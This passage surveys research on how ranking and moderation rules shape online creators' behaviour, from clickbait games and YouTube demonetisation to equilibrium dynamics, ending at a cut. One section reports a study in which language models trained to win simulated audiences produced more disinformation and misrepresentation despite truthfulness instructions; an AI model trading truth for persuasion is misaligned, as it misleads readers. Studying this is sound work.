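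Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, might improve quality because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. However, the last column of the table shows that viewers might not benefit. When gaming takes no effort, quality is as high as it can be under engagement ranking, but the extra clickbait cancels the benefit to viewers. When gaming takes more effort, creators sometimes settle for a plain item with little clickbait, and viewers are slightly better off.

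Quality can be low even when gaming the ranking takes creators no effort. If viewers fall into $N$ groups that differ enough in how much gaming they tolerate, a creator can count on winning only a small part of the audience and so invests little in quality. Immorlica and colleagues give a case in which average quality is then at most $1/N$, while ranking by quality would keep it at 2/3. With enough such groups, ranking by quality can also produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. However, platforms can't observe quality directly, which makes it hard to rank by.

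### When random ranking does better

Viewers in the table do far better under random choice than under engagement ranking. Under random choice, effort can't influence the recommendation, so creators make no effort and viewers get the basic benefit $\alpha$. Under engagement ranking, competition between creators uses up this benefit. Immorlica and colleagues proved that, with identical viewers, random choice is better for viewers whenever $\alpha$ is above zero. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, viewers get nothing under either method. The result depends on effortless content being worth watching, which is more plausible for a friend's holiday photos than for a documentary. With two types of viewer, either method can be better for viewers.

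The researchers tested one part of the theory on a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own Twitter feeds. They measured gaming by the anger that readers perceived in a tweet, and quality by its number of likes, then called favourites. The two measures had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. For non-political tweets in chronological feeds, the correlation was practically zero.

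Favourites are a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. Brady and colleagues cite evidence that outrage attracts likes and shares, so angry tweets could collect more favourites without being any better. The survey is therefore consistent with the prediction that quality and gaming rise together, but also with anger attracting engagement regardless of quality. It doesn't test what happens when gaming becomes harder, or the comparison with random ranking.

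### When good work pays too late

In the clickbait game, the platform evaluates each item before recommending it, so a good item can earn its creator a reward at once. If the platform has to judge new work by its creator's record, the reward comes later. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) studies how this delay affects creators' effort. In each round of the paper's model, a user arrives and the platform picks a creator before seeing anyone's new item. Better past work raises a creator's chance of selection, and a learning rate $\eta$ determines how much each past item counts. A creator earns 1 whenever the platform picks her, and she values a reward one round later at a fraction $\beta$ of the same reward today.

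Suppose effort $p$ costs $p^2$. One item made with effort $p$ raises the creator's chance of selection by at most about $\eta p$ in each later round. Over all later rounds, that is worth at most $\eta p \beta/(1-\beta)$ today, so the effort can pay for itself only if

$$p \le \frac{\eta\,\beta}{1-\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, effort cannot exceed 0.09 when $\eta$ is 0.01, or 0.009 when $\eta$ is 0.001. Standard learning algorithms often reduce $\eta$ over time to limit the effect of any single new result. Hu and colleagues proved that creators' effort then falls towards zero.

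Even with hourly updates, a low learning rate can give a new video very little weight against the 200 earlier ones on the same channel. Raising the rate may not solve the problem, because the game may then have no equilibrium in which all creators follow the same fixed plan.

Hu and colleagues instead propose that the platform permanently stop recommending any creator whose effort falls below a threshold. If $P$ creators share the audience equally, staying eligible is worth $\beta/P$ per round to each of them, so they will accept a cost of effort just below that. With ten creators and $\beta = 0.9$, effort can stay close to 0.3 in every round except the last, when there is no future reward to lose. If the threshold is too high, creators make no effort and accept removal.

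This remedy requires the platform to observe how much effort every creator makes, including creators it didn't recommend. The problem may be milder in practice, because a platform can examine a new video's title, images and sound before anyone watches it, so the creator gets part of the reward sooner.

### Attention as payment for effort

A platform can also account for creators' responses when choosing how to rank content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that rewards creators with attention. A creator's quality equals her ability times her effort, and she works only if the attention she receives is worth the effort. Viewers spend some time on every item and advertisement. The platform earns money only from advertisements, so it has to divide viewers' attention between selling it now and using it to motivate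 creators.

Suppose each viewer's attention is worth one unit of effort to a creator, and an item is worth watching if its quality is at least 1. With an audience of four, a creator can expect to recover at most four units of effort. If her ability is below 0.25, that isn't enough to make anything worth watching. If it is just above 0.25, it is enough, but only if all four people watch, because a smaller audience would justify too little effort. Exposure therefore jumps from zero to a substantial amount at a certain level of ability, a jump Chen and colleagues call an "attention cliff".

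A platform can profit from recommending an item that isn't worth a particular viewer's time, because the extra exposure makes the creator work harder, which improves the item for people who do value it. Creators of medium ability receive these "attention subsidies" from viewers interested in their subject. The most able creators may also receive them from viewers who prefer other subjects.

Chen and colleagues then let the platform pay creators money as well. Under a mild condition, the best scheme rewards less able creators with exposure alone. Creators above a certain ability all get the same exposure, and cash provides the extra incentive. When advertising becomes more profitable, attention becomes more valuable to the platform, so it pays creators more cash and makes fewer recommendations outside viewers' interests.

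Attention matters to creators even when the platform pays them nothing. Chen and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which anonymous users responded strongly to attention despite having little to gain in money or reputation. They also cite a projection by the market research company EMARKETER that sponsored content will provide 59% of US social media creators' revenue in 2026, and platform payouts 24%. On those figures, an average creator who lost platform payouts but kept her audience and sponsors would keep most of her income.

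In this model, all effort improves quality. On a platform where creators can also raise their scores with clickbait, some of the attention meant to reward good work would go to clickbait instead.

### Generative AI as a competitor

Generative AI makes text, images and video cheaper to produce. In the clickbait game, the effect depends on what becomes cheaper. A tool that writes sensational headlines for almost nothing lowers $\gamma$. In the table, a lower $\gamma$ raises quality but leaves viewers slightly worse off.

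A platform can also use an AI generator to compete with its own creators. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models this competition and holds human production costs fixed. Creators choose the quality of their work and whether to share it with the platform's generator, which improves as more creators share. Attention goes to each creator and to the generator in proportion to quality. The platform pays a fraction $\rho$ of the generator's revenue to the creators who shared.

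Suppose there are ten equally good creators, $\rho$ is 20%, and each creator's work, if shared, adds its full quality to the generator. If nobody shares, each creator gets 10% of the revenue. If only one shares, her portion rises to 10.9%. If all ten share, the generator takes half the attention, and each creator gets 6%, with 5% from her own audience and 1% from the platform. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

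Large creators have more reason to refuse to share, because their work would greatly strengthen a competitor. In the same example, a creator who supplied half of all human quality would gain from sharing only if $\rho$ were above 50%, or above 33% if everyone else had already shared.

### Language models tuned to win an audience

Creators can also have a language model write their posts and train it on what audiences prefer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how such training affects truthfulness. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 different people, each choosing between the two messages.

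El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the simulated audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for falsehoods and other faults. The table gives the share of messages with each fault before and after this second version:

| Task and fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
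|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, despite instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking number, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. After training, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of its untrained version. Some of the falsehoods were small. In one post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, the trained model wrote that 80 people had died, while the article reported at least 78. Llama's social media posts also became more popular after training, but their rate of disinformation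 fell.

The results also depended on how El and Zou simulated the audience. When they replaced biographies with demographic profiles listing details such as age, education and income, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales still increased. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 77% instead of 189%.

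El and Zou tested one set of messages, the Llama model's sales pitches, on real people. Participants preferred the trained model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the result with simulated customers. This is evidence that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to humans. The human test did not include false social media posts, so we can't tell from it how people would react to them.

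The simulated readers compared two posts without seeing the article behind them, so they had little chance of catching an invented detail. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. They also suggest that a simulated audience may favour writing that resembles its own style. The simulated readers also made each choice separately, so they could not stop following a creator they caught inventing deaths, as a real reader could.

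## How moderation changes what pays

Moderation changes which posts are worth making as well as which posts stay online. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made this argument in a November 2018 note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*. The full text appears in a Facebook employee's email to Dutch officials, which the Dutch health ministry released (Ministerie van VWS, 2020). Zuckerberg wrote that, on average, people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they disliked it. According to him, Facebook's research found this pattern wherever the company drew the line, including for suggestive photos that stopped short of nudity and offensive posts that stopped short of hate speech.

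### Why moving the line is not enough

Suppose posts range from 0 to 10 on a scale of provocation, and each step up the scale brings 10% more engagement per viewer. If Facebook bans everything from 8 upwards, the allowed posts with the most engagement per viewer are just below 8. If it lowers the limit to 6, they are just below 6. The ban removes the most provocative posts, but creators still get more engagement per viewer the closer they get to the limit.

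Zuckerberg's solution was to demote posts more heavily the closer they come to the line. If a post with provocation $x$ gets engagement per viewer $E(x)$ and exposure $D(x)$, its total engagement is $E(x)\,D(x)$. Provocation stops paying only if each step costs a larger percentage of exposure than it adds in engagement:

$$-\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)} > \frac{E'(x)}{E(x)}$$

In the example, each step toward provocation raises engagement per viewer by 10%. A 5% cut in exposure per step is too small to offset this, because 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 and total engagement still rises. A 15% cut is enough, because 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935. However, ranking already gives popular posts more exposure. If exposure rises in proportion to engagement per viewer, each step raises total engagement by 21%, and demotion has to cut exposure by more than 17% per step to cancel the gain.

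The cut also has to be gradual. A single heavy penalty for everything above 5 would create a new line at 5, and creators would stop just short of it. Facebook therefore needed software that could estimate how close a post was to the line, and Zuckerberg said it was training such software, mainly to detect clickbait and misinformation. This is hard, since even deciding which side of the line a post was on led Facebook's reviewers to make the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases for some types of content, by his account.

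Zuckerberg gave no figures for the rise in engagement and did not describe the research behind it. His claim that demotion would discourage provocative posts was a prediction. He said Facebook had already changed how it distributed suggestive photos, but not whether people then posted fewer of them. In January 2025 he announced a general loosening of moderation, complaining of "too much censorship", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*.

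### Deleting comments and hiding them

Facebook comments offer a partial test of whether lower visibility deters people from breaking rules. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examines 412 million public comments that adults in the United States posted in the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, the software hid the comment, and people saw it only if they changed the default setting to show all comments. If the score passed a higher threshold, the software deleted the comment and warned its author.

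A comment that scores just above a threshold is very similar to one that scores just below it, but the software treats them differently. Comparing what happens after each one therefore comes close to a randomised experiment. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. Here the threshold was not absolute, because user reports and other systems also affected which comments Facebook deleted. The researchers corrected for this with a ratio:

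$$\text{effect of deletion} = \frac{\text{jump in later rule-breaking at the threshold}}{\text{jump in the probability of deletion at the threshold}}$$

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per person, each deletion would have prevented 0.12 violations.

Among people with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12 per person, compared with an average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. It also reduced the number of comments people posted by 4.6, compared with an average of 13. The drop in rule-breaking persisted over four weeks, but the drop in commenting shrank until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People seem to have gone back to commenting but broken the rules less often.

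Deletion also prevented about 0.9 later violations by other participants in threads that had 20 comments or fewer at the time. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no clear effect in longer threads, where people are less likely to see any particular comment.

Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on its author or on the thread. For people with no recent violations, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.007 violations over the following week, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out an effect as large as that of deletion. This is weak evidence against Zuckerberg's prediction, because people whose comments were deleted received a warning, whereas someone whose comment Facebook hides may never find out. A professional creator who checks her views every day is more likely to notice a demotion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different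 threshold.

The study counted only the violations that Facebook acted on, so some of the apparent improvement after deletion may come from people who learned to word threats in ways that the software missed.

### Losing the right to earn

In early 2017, large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after finding their ads next to extremist videos, a boycott that became known as the "Adpocalypse". YouTube responded with stricter rules on which videos could earn money. In February 2018 it also restricted its Partner Program to channels with at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year.

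Another regression discontinuity study, *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023), used the new threshold to compare German channels just below 1,000 subscribers, which lost the right to earn, with channels just above, which kept it. Its main sample contained 484 channels with 900 to 1,200 subscribers. The two groups had behaved similarly in the six months before the change.

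In the six months after the change, channels that lost access uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month than those that kept it. The sample average was 3.2 videos a month, and about four-fifths of the channels had lost access. If the gap was the same across the sample, channels without access uploaded about 2.7 videos a month and the others about 5.5.

The researchers also reported lower quality and less diversity among channels that lost access. They measured quality by likes as a share of all likes and dislikes, which was 4.8 percentage points lower. They measured diversity by the number of different keywords a channel used each month to describe its videos, which was lower by 25, compared with an average of 42. The drop in diversity may largely result from the drop in uploads, because a channel that uploads half as many videos will use fewer keywords even if its videos are as varied as before.

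These estimates are fragile. When Abou El-Komboz and colleagues narrowed the range of subscriber counts, the effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. When they widened it, the effects became much smaller, and only the result for keywords remained significant. None was significant when they fitted curves instead of straight lines. They also had to leave out the 46% of initially selected channels that had closed by late 2020, although a statistical correction for this did not change the main results.

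Lost income probably does not explain the whole response. YouTube said 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think losing YouTube partner status also mattered, because creators may have taken it as a sign that YouTube no longer valued their work. Consistent with this, longer-established channels cut their uploads by 3.8 a month, while newer channels showed no clear drop. However, the study could not separate the effect of losing status from the effect of losing money, and a creator who had earned $50 in the previous year may have hoped to earn much more.

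YouTube raised the threshold largely to reduce the number of channels its staff had to review, so a rule aimed at offensive videos mostly discouraged creators who had done nothing wrong.

Rasskazova (2026), in *Content demonetisation and creators' participation*, studied the earlier 2017 changes with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among affected creators with the change among unaffected creators over the same period to remove trends common to both. She found that affected creators uploaded 10% fewer videos a week. The drop ranged from 1% to 12% depending on audience size, and from 8% to 12% depending on main video category. Between March and October 2017, 3.3% of the creators in her sample became inactive, though some would presumably have stopped anyway.

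The 10% drop is much smaller than the one in the German study, but the two studies cover different events. In 2017 YouTube broadened its rules on which content could earn money. In 2018 it expelled small channels from the Partner Program, regardless of what they posted. The German estimate is also imprecise, so the true effect could be much smaller than a halving. Both studies suggest that creators produce less when YouTube pays them less. Neither study measured whether YouTube's recommendations changed afterward.

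### Work that moves to Patreon

A creator who loses advertising income can look for money elsewhere, such as on Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription, usually for exclusive posts. Patreon has no advertisers, and its moderation is looser than YouTube's. In *YouTube "Adpocalypse"*, Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023) asked whether YouTube's stricter rules led creators to use Patreon.

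They began with a simple model in which a creator divides a fixed amount of effort between YouTube and Patreon. YouTube pays the same for every unit of effort, while Patreon pays less for each additional unit because the creator offers the most profitable extras first. Suppose she has ten hours a week, YouTube pays $5 an hour, and Patreon's return starts at $8 an hour and falls by $1 with each hour she works there. She will work on Patreon for three hours, until its return falls to $5, and spend the other seven on YouTube. If YouTube's pay drops to $4, she will move one more hour to Patreon.

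Each creator in the model also has a preferred level of toxicity and is worse off when she departs from it. When YouTube starts to punish toxicity, she tones down her videos there, but she has no reason to change her style on Patreon. The model therefore predicts that the total amount of toxic material on Patreon will rise because creators post more there, while the average post stays as toxic as before.

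To test this, Andres and colleagues followed more than 11,000 video creators on Patreon from August 2017 to August 2018. About 85% of them linked to YouTube from their Patreon page at some point that year. The researchers compared these creators with the rest, before and after YouTube's chief executive announced stricter enforcement in December 2017. Relative to the rest, creators with a YouTube link increased their posts for paying subscribers by about 7%, but not their free posts. Their subscriber numbers rose by about 13% and their earnings by about 14%.

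The results for toxicity also matched the prediction. The researchers used software to score the toxicity of post titles. The YouTube group's total score rose by about 9% compared with the control group, with no detectable change in the average score per post. Titles are only a rough guide to what is in a video, but the researchers could not see the content behind the paywall.

Andres and colleagues could not see the creators' output on YouTube, so they could not determine whether these people moved their effort or worked more overall. Subscriber numbers in the YouTube group also seem to have started rising before December 2017. They suggest that creators anticipated the new rules. But the two groups may already have been diverging, in which case the estimates would overstate the effect of YouTube's rules.

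A creator who moves to Patreon still depends on YouTube's ranking. Because Patreon does little to help users discover new creators, many creators advertise their Patreon pages in their YouTube videos. A creator with income from Patreon has less to lose from demonetisation, but demotion would still cut her off from future subscribers.

### How a neutral rule can silence a minority

Removing toxic posts can also discourage people who never write them. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen. The title comes from Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's 1974 theory that people who hold a minority view fall silent, which makes the majority view seem even more dominant than it is.

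Everyone in the model both reads and posts. Each person belongs to one of two political camps, one larger than the other, and some people in both camps write toxic posts. Readers dislike toxic posts and posts from the other camp, even polite ones. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to a post's camp as opposed to its toxicity. They may respond to a post with approval, hostility or not at all.

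The platform removes some of the toxic posts and treats both camps alike. The remaining posts then have less competition, so each one reaches more people. This is good for a civil creator only if those people are likely to be friendly. If a hostile reaction hurts as much as an approving one pleases, Bao and Liu's formulas reduce to an expected reward from the audience of

$$R\left(\tfrac{1}{4} - \alpha m\right)$$

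where $R$ is the reach of the post and $m$ is the other camp's share of all users. When $\alpha m$ is below 1/4, greater reach makes posting more attractive. When it is above 1/4, greater reach brings more hostility than approval, and some people stop posting.

Suppose 70% of users belong to one camp and 30% to the other. The majority's opponents are 30% of the audience, and the minority's are 70%. Stricter moderation then has the following effects on civil posts:

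| Weight on political camp, $\alpha$ | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | More posts | More posts |
| 0.36 to 0.83 | More posts | Fewer posts |
| Above 0.83 | Fewer posts | Fewer posts |

In the middle range, a neutral moderation rule looks biased. Bao and Liu also proved that, when both camps have the same number of toxic users, stricter moderation widens the gap between the two camps' satisfaction with what they read. Everyone sees less toxicity, but minority readers see a larger proportion of posts from the other side.

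The result depends on how much hostile reactions hurt creators. With a 70/30 split, minority creators never withdraw if a hostile reaction hurts them less than a quarter as much as an approving one pleases them. Bao and Liu cite a survey in which about 22% of creators said they censored themselves to avoid negative reactions, so the mechanism is plausible for at least some creators.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which may be small. One example uses the same 70/30 split with $\alpha = 0.5$ and assumes that a fifth of all users are toxic, half of them in each camp. If the platform goes from removing none of the toxic users' posts to removing all of them, the formulas imply that the proportion of civil users who post rises from 52.6% to 52.9% in the majority and falls from 47.4% to 47.1% in the minority. These numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about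 how much people enjoy posting for its own sake, and more extreme values would produce larger shifts.

The model also lacks a true spiral, in which silence causes more silence. The hostility that minority creators expect depends on how many users belong to the other camp, and nobody in the model leaves the platform. A spiral would require minority readers to leave as well, as in the earlier example of a user base that tips.

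Bao and Liu then relaxed the assumption that every post reaches both camps equally. A personalised feed shows minority creators' posts mainly to their own camp, which protects the creators from hostility but also shrinks their audience. This leads civil minority creators to post more only if readers care enough about political camp. Personalisation also protects toxic minority creators, and more of their posts survive when moderation is weak.

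A large enough group of readers who judge posts only by their tone can also help. If users dislike hostility as much as they like approval, moderation encourages these neutral users to post more only when they make up at least half of the platform. Otherwise they post less, because partisans on both sides respond coolly to them.

Reddit's ban on several toxic communities in 2020 was one of the events that motivated the model. Some of the toxic users became more active afterwards, but most, especially the less toxic, posted less or stopped. That fits the model, but they may have posted less simply because they had lost the places where they liked to post.

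The Facebook study casts doubt on the model's assumption that toxicity is a fixed trait. In that study, deletion made both the author and other people in short threads less likely to break the rules. If moderation also makes audiences less hostile, minority creators have less reason to fall silent.

### Creators as moderators

Creators in Bao and Liu's model can avoid hostility only by not posting. On most platforms, real creators can also moderate the comments under their own posts. They might have a reason to keep hostile comments if they believe that ranking rewards any kind of engagement. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) surveyed 584 creators about this choice, asking them to imagine a post with about 100 comments, of which about 10 subtly belittled the creator's gender, race, religion or another part of their identity.

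Participants rated three responses on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages:

| | Delete | Reply | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional safety | 5.03 | 3.66 | 4.65 |
| Public image | 4.50 | 4.40 | 4.20 |
| Reach through recommendations | 4.05 | 4.58 | 4.23 |
| Effort required | 3.21 | 4.70 | 3.43 |

Creators thought replying to comments would help their reach most and deleting them would help least. They also tended to believe that receiving some inappropriate comments would make a platform recommend their post slightly more, with an average rating of 4.58, where 4 meant no effect. This is plausible because X's published weights count a predicted reply much more heavily than a like.

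However, this belief did not predict what creators said they would do. They were more likely to choose a response if they expected it to protect them emotionally or improve their public image. After Shim and Jhaver controlled for those two motives, expected reach had almost no association with deleting or ignoring, and only a weak, statistically insignificant one with replying. Creators were also slightly more willing to delete or reply when they expected it to take more effort, so convenience does not seem to decide their choice.

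The survey asked creators what they would do in a hypothetical case, and few people would want to admit to keeping hateful comments for views. Earlier research by Shim and Jhaver found that some creators do tolerate toxic comments because they think ranking favours them. The insults in the scenario were also aimed at the creators themselves, giving them a strong personal reason to act. A creator whose commenters are insulting each other about an election has less need to protect herself and may be more tempted to let the argument continue.

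## When creators settle and when they cycle

Even if YouTube froze its ranking and its rules, creators would still react to one another, because a title that wins viewers this week may lose them once rivals copy it. These adjustments might eventually stop or go on forever. Game theorists have studied this question mostly for search engines, where website owners edit their pages to rank higher, but the same models fit any system that divides exposure among competing creators.

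A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each creator and none of them random, from which no creator can gain by changing her own choice while the others keep theirs. It is the creators' half of an equilibrium, with the platform held fixed. In the clickbait game, creators did randomise in equilibrium, so the content on such a platform would keep changing. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, proved that their model of competition for exposure always has an equilibrium if creators may randomise, but not always a pure one.

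Creators also have to find the equilibrium. In better-response dynamics, they take turns making any change that raises their own payoff. If every sequence of these changes eventually ends, the platform can count on stability without knowing how creators search for improvements.

### A race with no finish

Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, model creators who want exposure but also want to stay close to what they would have published anyway. Take two food bloggers, A and B, writing about the same soup. Position 0 is a long personal essay and position 1 is just the recipe. Both bloggers would like to publish the essay, and all their readers want the recipe. The search engine gives all the exposure to the page closer to 1 and splits it equally if there is a tie. A blogger at position $x$ with a share $r$ of the exposure gets

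$$u = r - 0.6\,x^2$$

Suppose the bloggers move in steps of 0.1 and always choose the most profitable position:

| Move | A's position | B's position | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A moves to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.994 | 0 |
| B moves to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.006 | 0.976 |
| A moves to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.946 | −0.024 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| A moves to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.514 | −0.384 |
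| B moves to 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.486 | 0.400 |
| A returns to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
| B slides back to 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.994 |
| A moves to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.976 | −0.006 |

Once B reaches 1, A cannot overtake. If she matches B, she gets half the exposure and a payoff of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so she does better by giving up and publishing her essay. B then has only an essay to beat and drops back to 0.1. A now needs only slightly more than 0.1 to overtake B, so the climb restarts with the roles reversed.

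No pair of positions is stable. If the bloggers are tied anywhere below 1, either can take all the exposure by moving up slightly. If they are tied at 1, each is losing money and would rather quit. If one is ahead, the other should drop back to 0, the leader should then move down to just above 0, and the other should then overtake.

Madmon and colleagues proved that this game has no pure equilibrium when the cost factor is above 0.5, and here it is 0.6. With a factor of 0.4, both bloggers would stay at 1 and earn 0.1 each. The race therefore ends only if half the audience is worth at least the cost of giving readers exactly what they want.

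In simulations with random starting points and two-dimensional content, most runs under this ranking rule cycled through the same climb and fall without settling. Nearly all the others stopped immediately, because the creator who was behind could not overtake the leader in a single step.

### Why a potential function ends the race

Some games have a single function $\Phi$ of everybody's choices that tracks every creator's incentives at once. Whenever creator $i$ changes her choice and the others stay put, the change in $\Phi$ equals the change in her payoff $u_i$:

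$$\Delta\Phi = \Delta u_i$$

$\Phi$ is a potential function, and a game that has one is a potential game. Each profitable move raises $\Phi$ by the amount the creator gains. If creators ignore gains smaller than some amount $\varepsilon$, every move raises $\Phi$ by at least $\varepsilon$. Since $\Phi$ has a maximum, creators must eventually stop moving, and at that point none of them can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing.

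The bloggers' race has no potential function $\Phi$. Their profitable moves eventually return them to earlier positions, so $\Phi$ would have to rise with every move and still end at its starting value.

### Softer ranking rules

In the race, a tiny lead brings all the exposure. Madmon and colleagues compared this winner-takes-all rule with two gentler ones. Let $d_i$ be the distance between creator $i$'s item and what users want, which is $(1-x_i)^2$ for the bloggers. The softmax rule gives creator $i$ the share

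$$r_i = \frac{e^{-\beta d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta d_j}}$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more the rule favours the closest item, and it approaches winner-takes-all as $\beta$ grows. The linear rule compares each creator with the average of her rivals:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n} + a\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d_j - d_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of creators, and the slope $a$ can be at most $1/n$, because a steeper slope could make a share negative.

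The linear rule always produces a potential game. With two bloggers and $a = 1/2$, A's payoff is

$$u_A = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-x_B)^2 - \tfrac12(1-x_A)^2 - 0.6\,x_A^2$$

B's position raises or lowers A's payoff by a fixed amount, but it has no effect on which position is best for A. That is 1/2.2, or about 0.45, whatever B does. A potential function for this game is

$$\Phi = -\sum_i \left[\tfrac12(1-x_i)^2 + 0.6\,x_i^2\right]$$

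It equals −1 when both bloggers start at 0, and its maximum is about −0.55. If they ignore gains below 0.01, they can make at most 45 moves before they stop.

Softmax does not guarantee that creators will settle. Madmon and colleagues proved that a rule that shares exposure in proportion to a score does not always produce a potential game, unless it gives everyone the same score. They also found a case in which two creators under softmax can cycle forever through four states. But each creator moves back and forth by only 1/64 of the width of the content space, which readers would hardly notice, and every softmax run in the simulations settled.

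The following table shows the results of applying the rules to the two bloggers. Relevance is $1-d$ for the page a reader sees, and the winner-takes-all figures are averages over one climb and fall.

| Ranking rule | Final position | Relevance to readers | Payoff per blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | None | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Linear, a = 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
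| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.11 |

At any given moment, winner-takes-all shows readers the best page available. Over time it does worse than a fairly strict softmax, because the bloggers keep abandoning the recipe. Madmon and colleagues found the same in their simulations with $\beta$ at 5 and 10. The improvement under softmax leaves the bloggers worse off, since they end up further from the essay they wanted to write. If softmax is too strict, with $\beta$ above about 25, half the audience no longer makes up for what each blogger gives up by moving to the shared position, and this equilibrium disappears.

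The linear rule's guarantee comes with weaker rewards for good items when many creators compete. With 100 creators, the slope can be at most 0.01, so a perfect item can get at most 2% of the exposure even if the other 99 are useless. The bloggers' final position would fall from 0.45 to 0.016, where a post is still an essay. Madmon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend the rule for niches with few competitors. They also proved that a curve cannot replace the straight line, because the shares would no longer always add up to one. A platform that also sets payments has other ways to create a potential game.

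*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) tested more crowded markets, with 2 to 100 creators competing for users whose tastes came from real film ratings. The creators took turns switching to their best available choice. Under softmax, they settled in all 360 runs at most settings, and in 342 at the setting closest to winner-takes-all. They settled in 357 runs under a rule that shared exposure in proportion to how well each item matched the user, and in 269 under winner-takes-all.

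Applying softmax to only the ten best-matching creators for each user did worse, with between 147 and 299 runs settling. In the polarisation model, this kind of restriction kept separate groups of creators from collapsing into one, so a rule that preserves variety may also make creators less likely to settle. Some of the runs that didn't settle may have needed more time, because each run had a maximum number of rounds. Stricter rules produced more engagement when creators did settle, which gives a platform a reason to accept some instability.

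### Creators who learn from regret

In better-response dynamics, creators move one at a time and never make a change that hurts them. A website owner who hires a search consultant may instead look back over the year and ask how much better she would have done by using the best single version of her page throughout. That difference is her regret, and she is a no-regret learner if her average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time.

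Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, asked which rules let such learners settle. They studied rules of the form

$$r_i = \frac{g(d_i)}{\sum_j g(d_j)}$$

where $g$ is positive and falls as an item gets further from what users want. If $g$ is concave, meaning that it falls at a steady or increasing rate, any group of no-regret learners converges to an equilibrium. Examples are $g(d) = b - d$ with $b$ above 1, and $g(d) = \ln(c-d)$ with $c$ above 2. Softmax is outside the guarantee because $e^{-\beta d}$ falls fastest at the start.

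Concavity keeps each creator's payoff free of the cliffs and false peaks that make a small change suddenly worthwhile. It also limits how much a platform can reward relevance. If distances run from 0 to 1, an item at distance 0.5 must get at least half as much exposure as a perfect match, whereas under softmax with $\beta = 5$ it would get 8% as much.

The theorem is about average positions. A blogger who alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 averages 0.5, but her readers never see a stable page. Madmon and colleagues suggest that each creator could eventually adopt her own average and stay there. This wasn't necessary in their simulations, because the pages themselves also stopped changing.

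### Sometimes showing nothing

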